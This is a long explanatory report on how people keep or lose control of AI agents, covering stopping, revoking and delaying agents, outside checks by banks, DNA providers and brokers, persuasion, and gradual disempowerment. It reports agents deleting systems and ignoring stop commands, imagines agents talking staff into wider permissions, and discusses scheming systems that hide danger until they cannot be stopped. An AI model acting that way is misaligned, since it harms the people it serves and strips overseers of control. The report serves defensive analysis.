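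All four requirements concern what people can do, not what an AI system wants or has. The paper can therefore claim that people lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence floods a court, the judges may no longer be able to tell which evidence is real in the time they have. The court would then have lost some control over its cases, but no AI system would have gained any. By the paper's account, an AI agent named Kiro deleted and rewrote a computing environment at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. People who depended on the service could not do what they had planned, and the agent gained nothing from the incident.

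The claim follows easily from the definition, but the definition is very broad. The delivery firm would also lose control if a snowstorm closed the roads. The paper accepts this kind of consequence and says that people should always specify who has lost control and of what. This makes the definition less practical than the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues for a regulator who needs a threshold for emergency action.

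This view is more helpful to someone planning how to stop an AI system, because it directs attention to what happens after the stop. A company might shut down a faulty payroll agent within a minute, then find that nobody on the staff remembers how to run the payroll. It would have regained control of the agent but not of the payroll, and its employees would still go unpaid.

### What the minutes cost

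The value of a quick response is easiest to see with a simple formula. If an agent does harm at a steady rate,

damage = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Suppose the invoice agent starts sending a 4,000 euro payment to a wrong account every five minutes, which is 800 euros a minute. A clerk notices after 30 minutes. It takes another 20 to reach the head of finance and get a decision, and the IT department needs 10 to shut the agent down. Over those 60 minutes, the company loses 48,000 euros, less whatever it can recover.

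| Improvement | Notice | Decide | Stop | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 10 | 48,000 |
| An automatic alert reports the mismatched account | 5 | 20 | 10 | 28,000 |
| The clerk has authority to stop the agent | 30 | 2 | 10 | 33,600 |
| A stop button takes effect within a minute | 30 | 20 | 1 | 40,800 |
| All of these | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6,400 |

The stop button alone saves the least time, although it is the measure people are most likely to think of first. Giving the clerk authority costs almost nothing and saves twice as much time. The ranking would differ in a company with good alerts and slow machinery, so it makes sense to measure all three times before paying to shorten one of them.

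It may be optimistic to assume that people notice a problem within 30 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues report that, where developers' public documents give a figure, human review of a suspicious interaction comes about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe this kind of monitoring as happening after an agent has finished its session, and some sessions last for hours or days. If the invoice agent went wrong one hour into an eight-hour session, it would send 336,000 euros in wrong payments over the remaining 420 minutes, before the review began. The review can help people recover the money and prevent a repeat, but it happens too late to stop the session. That requires other controls, and the public documents describe classifiers that block some risky actions as they happen.

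Carlucci and colleagues set three requirements. People must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If they fall behind, they must slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until they catch up. If damage has already occurred, they must halt the agent, review everything it did in the meantime, repair the harm and fix the cause of the delay before letting it resume.

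The formula assumes a constant rate of harm, which is often wrong. If the agent kept starting helpers that repeated its mistake, and the rate of harm doubled every 20 minutes, an hour's delay would cost about 162,000 euros. Cutting the delay to 30 minutes would reduce the loss to about 42,000 euros, roughly a quarter, whereas at a constant rate halving the delay would only halve the loss.

The ability to stop an agent doesn't help if a single command does all the damage. If an agent sends the entire 48,000 euros in one instant transfer, even alert staff have nothing left to stop. For such actions, the company has to rely on checking them beforehand or reversing the result. How much this weakens the view depends on what share of agents' actions is irreversible.

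### Detecting a problem and deciding to act

The time it takes to decide depends largely on whether people have settled in advance who may stop an agent and when. Carlucci and colleagues compared the safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents that AI developers publish. They found that developers name someone who can authorise a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit is complete. Developers also say that they can pause or restrict a model, or replace it with a weaker and more trusted one, but not who would give the order. Each company may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot check, and an employee who sees a problem at night may not know whom to call.

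Even when it is clear whom to call, people may hesitate to stop a system that earns money or that other services depend on. According to the December 2025 study, decision-makers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit that it needs to stop. The clerk in the invoice example might also fear being blamed for a false alarm, unless the company has made clear that stopping the agent in good faith is acceptable.

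RAND studied the same problem at the scale of a national emergency. Somani and colleagues reported in July 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate one. Detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent validation. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can change and run them without the developer's knowledge.

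For *detection*, they recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. Developers and researchers should improve the tests, while governments should share information more widely and track computing resources. For *escalation*, they want developers to write clear protocols and rehearse them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns. For *containment*, developers should prepare rapid, flexible measures and support research into better ones. Governments should also help secure a trained model's numerical weights so that nobody can steal the model and run it elsewhere.

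The advice on escalation seems the easiest to act on because it requires no scientific advance. A company could immediately adopt a rule that any duty engineer may pause an agent that has changed its own permissions, and that someone must inform the chief executive within the hour. Detection is harder, partly because there is no consensus on which warning signs matter.

The most serious objection to this view concerns containment, which Somani and colleagues warn may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A system that schemed in Carlsmith's sense would give people nothing to notice until stopping it had become difficult. The formula would then measure only the last few minutes of a problem that had been developing for months. People who favour this view therefore still need some precautions from the other views, such as limits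 on what a system can reach.

### Ending the process

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Summer Yue typed commands to stop an agent that was working on her email inbox. The commands failed, and she had to stop it from outside the conversation by ending the process by hand.

A typed "stop" is input to the model, like the instructions that failed to protect the database on Replit. It works only if the model receives it in time and acts on it. Ending the process does not depend on the model's response, because the operating system stops running the program. Carlucci and colleagues therefore treat chat commands and ending an instance as different controls that fail in different ways. A harness could combine the convenience of a chat command with the reliability of ending the process if it intercepted the word "stop" and ended the session itself.

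Yue could end the process, but an operator may need time to reach the right machine, and the agent can keep doing damage in the meantime. A company whose agents run in a distant data centre needs a way to stop them remotely that works even when they are busy or unresponsive.

Carlucci and colleagues also note that programs the agent started earlier can keep running after its process is ended, and that automated systems may already have picked up its output and passed it on. An operator facing a list of similar instances may end the wrong one. Some shutdown procedures ask a program to finish what it is doing and close itself, so an unresponsive program can keep running indefinitely. A thorough shutdown would cover every process the agent started, force each one to close after a short wait, and then confirm that nothing is still running.

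The agent may also have become so important that nobody can safely turn it off. If a hospital's booking, billing and laboratory systems all depend on one agent, shutting it down could harm patients. Carlucci and colleagues would not allow a deployment to reach this state. If one does, they would have the company restore its ability to shut down the agent before the agent takes any more safety-relevant actions. If normal shutdown still fails, people can cut the agent off through the underlying infrastructure, isolate it from the network or revoke its credentials.

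### Revocation and isolation

Revocation takes away the agent's means of acting. It can be useful when nobody is sure which machine the agent is running on, because the company can cancel its bank key without finding the process. But the cancellation has to reach every system that accepts the key. Carlucci and colleagues describe cases in which someone changes the official policy but the agent keeps its old access through a credential issued before the change. The administrator's screen then shows a restriction that is not yet in force.

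To reduce this risk, the bank's system can check that a key is still valid each time someone uses it, or the company can issue keys that expire quickly. If keys last ten minutes and the bank does not check for revocation, the agent might keep paying for up to ten minutes after the order, which would cost another 8,000 euros in the example. Shorter lifetimes reduce the loss, but keys must then be renewed more often, and a failed renewal interrupts legitimate work.

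Delegation makes revocation harder. Suppose the invoice agent has delegated all foreign payments to a helper agent with its own key. If the company cancels only the invoice agent's key, the foreign payments continue. The company could avoid this by making the helper's key valid only as long as the invoice agent's key is. It would also need a record of every permission one agent passed to another.

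Even then, revoking access does not undo what agents have already done with it. If an agent has misused excess permissions, Carlucci and colleagues require the company to revoke any credentials derived from those permissions, remove accounts or services the agent created, and restore the settings it changed. If a helper belongs to another organisation, the company can refuse its requests but may have no power to stop it.

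*Isolation* leaves the process running but cuts its connections to other systems. Investigators can then examine the agent as it was at the time of the incident, and can reconnect it if the alarm was false. The agent can still damage anything isolated with it, and payment orders that have already reached the bank will go through. Operators have to keep their own connection to the agent separate from the ones they cut, or they will lose the feedback they need. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls, malware detection and similar security tools essential for containing a loss-of-control event, but possibly insufficient.

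### Delay and undo

A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to notice and cancel it. In the example, the company needs *T* = 60 minutes to notice, decide and stop. If the harness holds every payment for *D* minutes and the company cancels all held payments when it stops the agent, the damage becomes

800 × (T − D), or zero if D is at least T

A 45-minute hold reduces the loss from 48,000 to 12,000 euros, and a 60-minute hold prevents it. Few suppliers would notice an hour's delay in paying an invoice due on Friday.

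The calculation holds only if people can detect the problem from the requests themselves. If the company finds out about wrong payments when suppliers complain that they have not received their money, a delay postpones the complaints by the same amount, so the company gains no time to stop the payments. Delay therefore works best with a system that checks the waiting payments and alerts people to problems. Delay is of little use for actions whose value depends on speed, such as disconnecting a damaged power line.

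Undo lets users run an action first and judge it afterwards. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for running a language model's programs and tool calls, calls this *post-facto validation*. Users can roll back an action if they do not like the result, so they need not approve every step in advance. The design pairs undo with *damage confinement*, which limits how far the effects of a bad action can spread. For the invoice agent, a separate bank account holding only one day's money would limit the damage in the same way.

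Judging a result is often easier than judging a request. A manager may not understand a command that reorganises a folder of contracts but can see at once that half of them have disappeared. *GoEX* envisioned systems that would work with minimal human verification. More recent designs, including Anthropic's auto mode and *Kairos*, combine undo with checks before an action is taken.

Actions differ greatly in how well people can undo them. A company can restore an earlier version of a document exactly if it kept a copy that the agent could not alter. It can correct a mistaken order with a second order, but it may have to pay for the return. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, the company cannot make the stranger forget what was in it. An undo button that covers all three would give a false sense of security unless it showed what each reversal would achieve.

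Reversing an action late can also cause new harm, because other people may have built on the result. If a company restores yesterday's copy of its customer database, it removes the agent's errors along with every genuine order placed today. Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios include corrections that add to the damage. With a detailed record of individual changes, a company can reverse only the bad ones, but someone still has to identify them.

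Sometimes the company cannot reverse an action itself. Its records and backups don't help it recall a settled payment, for example, and the outcome depends on the recipient and the two banks.

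## The view that whoever carries out the action should check it

On this view, the main check belongs with whoever carries out the request. An agent and the company that runs it can only ask for money to move. It takes a bank to move it, just as it takes an exchange to match a trade and a laboratory to make a gene. The two banks that must agree to recall a payment could have refused it before it went through.

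Many of the severe harms that people fear from AI can happen only if another party carries out an action, such as a bank or a company that makes DNA to order. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these DNA companies "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". Whoever carries out the action can refuse however the developer trained the AI. They can also refuse when the AI company's own gate has failed, because their check runs on a separate organisation's computers. They can apply the same standard to people and machines, and one careful bank protects against badly built agents used by any of its customers.

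Parties like these already check requests in several fields, but the law behind their checks varies from binding rules to statements of intent.

### DNA made to order

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company as a text file and receive the DNA by post. Most orders are harmless, but a few contain *sequences of concern*, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that DNA synthesis companies like his own compare each order with known sequences of concern. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Recent standards share the rule that providers should verify every customer's identity but need to check legitimacy and intended use only when an order includes a sequence of concern, according to *Implementing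 emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. Evidence for these further checks may include publications, permits and approval from the customer's institution (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*).

The United States replaced its rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records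 for at least eight years. A violation can make a buyer ineligible for federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. Here the check is in the equipment that carries out the action. The machine must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

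Private buyers remain outside the policy. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds, so many suppliers have a strong reason to comply. But an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to screen. One, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither bill had passed when NTI wrote about them on 12 November.

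Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that the European Union and New Zealand have proposed binding rules, while British guidance is voluntary. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, export-control law is the main means of enforcement in most places, and it penalises a provider only for sending dangerous sequences abroad without the right licence.

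### Brokers and stock exchanges

Financial markets have dealt with fast, faulty software for longer. Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. With few exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading.

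The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market because it did not detect that earlier ones had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

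The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and it had not connected its capital limits to the account where the unwanted shares piled up. Knight was both the firm making the trades and the broker responsible for checking them. The exchanges received valid orders from a registered broker and carried them out. An outside broker with a working limit could have rejected most of the orders without understanding what had gone wrong inside Knight.

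Exchanges have their own check, based on prices. They pause trading in a stock if its price stays outside a set band, and they halt the whole American market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. Further limits apply at 13 and 20 percent. These halts protect other investors from a collapse, but a market-wide halt could not have saved Knight, whose losing trades were spread over many stocks and barely moved the index.

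### Interlocks in industrial plants

An *interlock* is a device that blocks or forces an action according to the physical state of the equipment. Suppose software controls the flow of chemicals into a reactor. A separate sensor measures the pressure, and if the pressure passes a fixed limit, a separate controller closes the feed valve, regardless of what was ordered, by whom, or why.

The check's value depends on its separation from the system it checks. The international standard IEC 61511 therefore calls for a plant's safety system to be independent of its ordinary control system. If both used the same sensor, one false reading could mislead both. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia because the safety system was not adequately separated from the outside world. The check still worked, as the controllers detected a fault and shut the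 plant down.

American law supports interlocks indirectly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants with large quantities of listed hazardous chemicals to document their safety systems, including interlocks, and to follow accepted engineering practice. In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, which advises operators to keep people involved in decisions, build in fail-safes and avoid letting language models make safety decisions.

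Another reason to keep AI out of the interlock is technical. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of research on AI in critical infrastructure, that protective systems that use AI can make a disturbance worse if they react to one another's corrections. A fixed pressure limit is less likely to do this because it can do little more than close the valve.

Interlocks only work, though, for dangers that engineers can measure and equipment that has a safe state to fall back on. A reactor can usually stop safely, but a power grid that disconnects itself to protect its equipment leaves hospitals running on generators. An agent can also do great financial damage, such as ruining every batch a factory makes, while the pressure an interlock monitors stays in its normal range.

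### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In a nuclear command chain, people carry out the action. The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons, but officers have to authenticate the order and act on it. The two officers in a missile launch centre must act together, so neither can launch alone. They check that the order is genuine and comes from someone with the authority to give it. They do not decide whether the order is wise, but they must refuse one that is clearly illegal.

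An AI system that could issue or carry out such an order would remove these checks. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment that does not define human control or give either country a way to verify what the other does.

Congress followed in December 2024 with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under the provision, it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The provision is stronger than the joint statement because it is law, but it carries no penalty. It also allows AI in early warning and planning, so people could make the final decision, as the policy requires, based on an assessment that came largely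 from a machine.

### What a receiver has to know about an agent

An interlock can work regardless of who wants the valve open, but banks, brokers, DNA providers and launch officers need to know who is making a request, because the same request may be proper from one party and dangerous from another. When an agent makes the request, they need to know whose agent it is, what authority it has, and who is accountable for it if something goes wrong.

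These questions are difficult even without AI. Seltzer and colleagues point out that one person often orders DNA for a whole laboratory, so the provider may vet the buyer without screening everyone who will use the DNA. An AI agent that orders for the buyer adds another party between the provider and those users.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for identifying AI agents and checking claims about them. *Identity binding* would connect an agent, or a particular action, to a person or company with legal responsibility. *Certification* would let others check claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An *agent ID* would identify one running instance and point to this information. A website that found an instance misbehaving could then block it and contact the party responsible, without blocking every agent built on the same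 model.

An ID does not show that anyone authorised a particular request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. The agent would present three digitally signed records: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and a *delegation token* stating what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long. The receiving service could verify the signatures without trusting the agent's own account of its powers.

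In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how existing standards could apply. The paper is an early step and does not oblige a bank to recognise any agent's credentials.

For the bank in the invoice example, a delegated credential would change what comes with the 4,000 euro order.

| What the bank needs to know | The order as it is now | The order with a delegated credential |
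|---|---|---|
| Whose agent is it? | The key identifies the company, but may not show that an agent sent the order | The company, and this instance of its invoice agent |
| What may it do? | Make transfers of any size | Pay suppliers on a signed list, below 5,000 euros each and up to 20,000 euros a day, until Friday |
| Who answers for it? | The company, under its contract with the bank | The company, with the head of finance named as the person who delegated the authority |

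With the credential, the bank would reject an order for 6,000 euros even if the company's gate had crashed and let it through. The company could still make the payment if a finance officer signed the order separately. If the harness sent six orders for 4,000 euros in a day, the bank would reject the sixth.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. If the account belonged to someone other than the printer, the company would receive a warning. But the company could still go ahead, so the check is useful only if the harness shows the warning to a person or stops the payment.

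The bank would still let some bad payments through. It has neither the purchase order nor the delivery records, so it can't catch a misread amount or an invoice for goods that never arrived. If a planted instruction misleads the agent, the agent still presents the same valid credential, so the limits cap the loss but don't prevent it.

An ID system also identifies only the agents whose operators take part. A bank can require credentials because its customers have contracts with it and cannot move money otherwise. A public website that many people visit without signing in has much less power to require them.

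### When a buyer can go elsewhere

A refusal protects the public only if the requester cannot get the same thing from someone else. According to data cited by Zakaria and colleagues, only 69 of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without publishing it. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the providers they used, largely because few of those countries had clear rules.

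Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Gammack observes that a provider that skips it may win the order over a competitor that screens.

Even a high standard at every company can add up to weak protection. Suppose each supplier refuses a dangerous order nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* suppliers accepts it is

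1 − 0.9ⁿ

With ten suppliers, this comes to about 65 percent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Seltzer and colleagues worry about "venue shopping", in which a customer refused by one provider tries the next.

A buyer can also divide an order so that no single supplier sees all of it. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 providers shipped pieces of a dangerous influenza virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the industry's screening consortium in the test. The customer check failed at nearly every provider, and no one checked what the combined orders amounted to. The invoice agent's daily limit has the same weakness. One bank can add up all of the day's payments, but if the company used three banks, each would see only its own share.

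Seltzer and colleagues propose that providers pool information about orders and customers through a network that protects them from liability for taking part. Aviation companies already share safety data this way. In the example above, the other nine suppliers would then learn of the first refusal, and the buyer would run a greater risk with each attempt. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also recommends cross-provider records to find split orders. Such a network needs most providers to join, and they would have to share commercially sensitive information with their competitors' agent.

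Objections about cost and coverage have also drawn replies. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* offers free automated screening, which could make governments less afraid of putting their own companies at a disadvantage. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty because foreign providers will want access to the American market. Zakaria and colleagues would rather have many companies adopt basic checks than demand the most advanced methods from every provider at once, reasoning that several imperfect layers can catch what any one of them misses.

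These replies make a good case for improving DNA screening, but its supporters do not expect it to be enough. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, argue that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and that the abilities of AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate. They aim for more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030. They also accept that screening may become less reliable than they had hoped, and are starting work on other points in the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and the trade in live pathogens.

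General-purpose services, by contrast, have no equivalent of a sequence of concern. A cloud company rents out computers without knowing what most of the programs on them are for. An email provider delivers an instruction to switch off a pump in the same way as any other message. To check such actions, these companies would have to read their customers' private information, and they would still lack the facts needed to judge whether the pump should be switched off.

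A defender of the view can answer that such services are often not the last step. The email about the pump has no effect until an operator acts on it, and the operator can refuse or an interlock can block the action. Some general services also have people who review submissions, such as the volunteer who rejected an agent's code for an open-source project. Where the service is the last step, it can still verify customers' identities, limit new accounts' usage, and close accounts after complaints. These measures apply to all of a customer's activity alike, so they are better at limiting the scale of harm than at preventing any particular act.

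### Authority on paper

Having the right to refuse is also different from being able to use it. Thapa and colleagues distinguish nominal authority from effective control, which is what determines the outcome when a system is under attack or strain. They screened 250 records on AI and critical infrastructure, kept 226, and found 40 that dealt with control.

The main example is a company that runs an electricity grid and uses an AI assistant to help handle incidents. Someone corrupts a source the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. The operator has full authority to refuse but, in practice, does not control the result.

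Thapa and colleagues trace the gap partly to *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and partly to systems that act faster than people can review or approve. They also find that operators are often given principles such as human oversight without a procedure for applying them, so staff may not know who can override a recommendation or what to fall back on. Their survey brings together published research and does not count incidents, so it offers an explanation for the gap but no estimate of how often it occurs.

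The same gap could undermine the independence that makes an outside check attractive. Thapa and colleagues warn that several operators may depend on the same AI model, so compromising it would affect all of them at once. If the company's gate and the bank's fraud check both used that model, the same model would judge the payment twice.

Time is the more immediate limit for the bank. Its staff have the authority to hold a suspicious payment and call the company, but EU rules require an instant transfer in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds. No employee can review the invoice agent's payment in that time, so the bank can refuse it only if the automatic checks it set up beforehand flag it.

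## Does every route to loss of control pass through an action that can be checked?

The bank's automatic checks need a payment order to examine, and the company's gate needs a tool call. In one sense there is always something to examine, because no output takes effect by itself. But a check helps only if it can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and people could lose control through actions that each look acceptable when examined. An AI system might persuade people, who then act on their own authority. Many systems might do permitted work that together shifts power away from people. A system might also write code that becomes part of its successor or of the checks on it.

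Supporters of checking consequential actions can answer that all of these routes have control points, though not always at a single action. A check may apply to a total, such as the invoice agent's daily limit, or to an institution's decision, such as whether to release a new model.

### Persuading the person who holds the key

Suppose the invoice agent mentions in every weekly summary how many suppliers have complained about slow approvals, and the head of finance responds by raising its limit per payment from 5,000 to 20,000 euros. The agent has only written text. The head of finance had the authority to change the limit, and the gate correctly enforces the new one. Stix and colleagues warned that systems may talk people into granting permissions, which this agent has done without anyone breaking a rule.

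The argument also applies to systems that can only give advice. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), such a system gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers determine how fast that happens. A developer may show before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm depends on how readily the user acts on an answer, which changes with use. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 2,000 answers are seriously wrong and the user spots the error whenever they check. A new user who acts on 5 percent of answers without checking would act on one wrong answer. If the same user later acts on 90 percent without checking, they would act on 18, even though the system is just as accurate as before and need not have a harmful goal.

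It is easier to measure how persuasive current systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

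| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much further AI moved people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had researched the issues for pay and could win up to 1,000 pounds. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap in persuasiveness, but it closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a debater's messages. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false. A company might therefore cap the length of any message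 in which an agent asks for wider access.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had chatted with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

In a follow-up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for permissions, because a higher spending limit stays in force after the person who granted it changes their mind.

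In these experiments, the AI competed with experts to persuade paid survey participants, who had no responsibility for the policy and at most a pound at stake. The participants had no password to protect, no rule to follow and no colleague to consult, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The results do not show that an AI system could talk an administrator into handing over access, or that it would try. An administrator might resist better, but might also deal with the same agent every day for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

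Changes to permissions do have a control point, because raising a limit or issuing a key is itself an action that a gate can hold. The company can require approval from a second person who does not read the agent's messages and who looks at the suppliers' complaints directly. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the head of finance may repeat the agent's arguments to that person in good faith. An experiment with real administrators could measure how much weaker. If second approvers granted unwarranted access almost as often as the people the agent had spoken to, the control point would provide very little protection.

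Ordinary advice has no comparable point at which to intervene. A company can only check advice in aggregate, for example by counting how often staff accept it unchanged and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If staff kept missing the errors even after a warning, the company might be unable to fix the problem without withdrawing the agent. When the person being advised is a voter or a donor, nobody should have the power to block the action. Control then rests with the institutions that build and deploy the system. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend more on those institutions than on its audiences.

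### Permitted work that adds up

The company may later let the agent choose suppliers and then draft the budget. Each change saves money, a manager approves it, and competitors make the same changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a great many decisions like these could permanently deprive humanity of influence over its future, even if every AI system does what its operator asked and none seeks power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets aside a similar scenario, which it calls passive loss of control.

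Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important reason, they argue, is that these systems cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, and soldiers drawn from the population may refuse to fire on it. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. AI could put many more states in that position if profits from AI replace taxes on wages and machines replace officials and soldiers.

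Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition works against people who notice this and try to stop it, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose to one that does not. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on influencing law and public opinion.

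Competition may not be necessary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent required to protect people's welfare could bring about the same end state by following its own best strategy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still take part in it.

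The main objection is that people would resist losing influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the main driver of events. He points out that in their account, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as depositors do when a rumour starts a bank run. Fear of losing influence could produce movements, laws and conflicts that change the course of events long before the loss is complete.

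This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because Jedlička predicts serious social conflict rather than a smooth correction. Resistance is also easiest early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, but the loss of control may be hard to see at that stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect such subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It also notes that the idea still needs a formal framework to define it, even for military systems alone.

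The evidence is also thin, because the argument relies on history and incentives rather than a measured decline in human influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite labour's share of American GDP, which has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. A sustained fall would support their argument, but would not by itself show that people had lost political power.

Checks on individual actions could not stop this process, because the purchases, dismissals and budgets that make it up are lawful and mostly sensible. A check would have to apply to their total. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that could track this total across a society, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount these systems spend without supervision. But nobody yet knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous, and no one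 has the authority to block further steps everywhere.

That authority would have to come from institutions. Governments could, for example, require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and countries that impose limits may fall behind those that do not. Institutions could therefore provide a control point, but so far this is largely a proposal.

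*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a useful test of whether people can preserve or restore meaningful agency as they delegate more to AI. A tax office or hospital could try this on a small scale by running one of its functions without AI for a month. If governments and large companies had accurate measurements, legal authority and public support, and still could not take functions back without unbearable losses, that would be strong evidence that no control point remained.

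### Code that becomes part of the next system

The most concrete evidence concerns AI systems that help to build AI systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's shared codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's own figure counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the attribution misses some lines and the remainder includes code generated by other programs. The figure does not measure how much of the important code Claude wrote, since one line that decides which training data to use may matter more than a thousand lines of a web page.

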